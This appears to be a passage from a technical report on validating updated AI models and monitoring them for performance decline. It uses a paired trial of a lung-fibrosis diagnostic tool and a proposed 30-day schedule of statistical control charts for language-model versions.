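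An update to Fibresolve provides an example of such a test. Fibresolve analyses chest scans to help diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring disease of the lungs, and its second version also uses the patient's age, sex and lung capacity. In *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues (2026) ran both versions on the same 300 patients, 83 of whom had the disease. The plan allowed a loss of up to ten percentage points.

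| Measure | Version 1 | Version 2 | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of patients with the disease correctly identified | 41.0% | 44.6% | +3.6 points (−1.2 to +9.1) |
| Share of patients without it correctly identified | 86.6% | 88.0% | +1.4 points (−0.5 to +3.7) |

The second version passed easily, but it correctly identified only three more patients in each group, which is weak evidence of an improvement. Using the same patients for both versions made the comparison much more precise, as using the same questions does for a probe set. The standard error for the first row was about 2.6 points, whereas two separate groups of this size would have given 7.7.

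The margin was generous, since a drop of ten percentage points from 41% would mean missing about a quarter of the patients whom the first version identified. Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues, some of whom work for the manufacturer, based the margin on the lower end of the first version's confidence interval. That value depends on how precisely the trial measured the first version, but a specification limit should be based on the consequences of a missed diagnosis.

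Only 43 of 794 AI devices authorised from 2023 to 2025 had such a plan, according to Eglovitch (2026) in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*. The European Union's AI Act contains a similar exception for changes that a provider defined in its first assessment, but according to *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act*, the Act does not specify how detailed the definition must be.

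Medical devices are also an easier case than most language models. According to *AEGIS*, manufacturers generally lock a device's model after authorisation, so its behaviour should stay fixed between controlled updates and a baseline can last. Even so, the FDA's database of harmful incidents does not capture gradual decline, because it is not a reportable event. *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* also notes that the plans do not permit unrestricted replacement of the model, which many chatbot updates involve. An operator can still borrow the basic rule of setting the margin before seeing the results.

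### A schedule for a version that lasts 30 days

There is little evidence on how well any such procedure works in practice. In the review by Naveed and colleagues, 78 sources presented a monitoring approach or tool, but only nine of them evaluated it in live production. The following schedule for the ten-length chart is therefore based on calculation. It assumes that the questions are the same every day, that the noise is as assumed earlier, and that the operator controls the releases and has data from several earlier versions.

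| Time | Measurements | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Seven days before release | New and current versions, once a day each | Whether to release the new version |
| Days 1 to 7 | Daily curve, judged by T1 against the seven earlier curves | Whether there is a large fault |
| End of day 7 | Mean of the first week compared with the mean before release | Whether the live version matches the tested one |
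| Days 8 to 30 | Daily curve, judged by T1 and an EWMA against all 14 curves | Whether there is a fault or a slower decline |
| Days 24 to 30 | Next version as well, once a day | Whether to release the next version |

With a margin of 0.02, the new version passes if its mean is no more than 0.0089 below the current version's and no more than 0.0113 below the original's. The second limit is looser because the original has 30 stored curves, so its mean is known more precisely. If every version is 0.005 worse than the last, each passes the first comparison about 72% of the time. But the fourth new version is 0.02 worse than the original, so it has only a 5% chance of passing the second. The operator has to regrade the original's stored answers whenever the grader changes.

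Seven runs are too few for a strict test at each length. For an equally good version to have a 90% chance of passing at all ten lengths, the margin at each would have to be about 0.085. A smaller loss at one length could therefore go undetected, so the operator may want extra runs at the lengths that matter most.

The seven curves from before the release then start the new baseline. T1 uses the spread from earlier versions, with slightly wider limits because the centre is uncertain. At a false-alarm rate of 0.005, it detects a fall of 0.15 at one length on about half the days in the first week, compared with 61% when the baseline is exact.

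The comparison at the end of day 7 checks for faults that appear only on the live servers, which would otherwise contaminate half of the new baseline. The difference between the two weekly means has a standard error of 0.0068, so a fall of 0.02 is about three standard errors. If the means agree, the operator pools the 14 curves and keeps the centre fixed while the version is in use.

From day 8, the EWMA's limit is 0.0162 instead of 0.0126. The expected running average crosses this limit eight days after a fall of 0.02, which leaves time to act if the fall occurs in the first half of the month. After a fall of 0.01, the expected average never reaches the limit, so this chart would usually miss a fall that small. T1 and the EWMA together would cause a false alarm in roughly one version out of six.

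The side-by-side week adds about 180 million input tokens to the 770 million that a month of daily curves uses. Users of a hosted endpoint can follow the same schedule only if the provider offers a preview of the new version. If the provider keeps the old version available for a week after the release, they can make the comparison, but they will be using the new version while they test it. If the provider does neither, they have to spend the first seven of the version's 30 days collecting data for a new centre, and they have no chart during that time.
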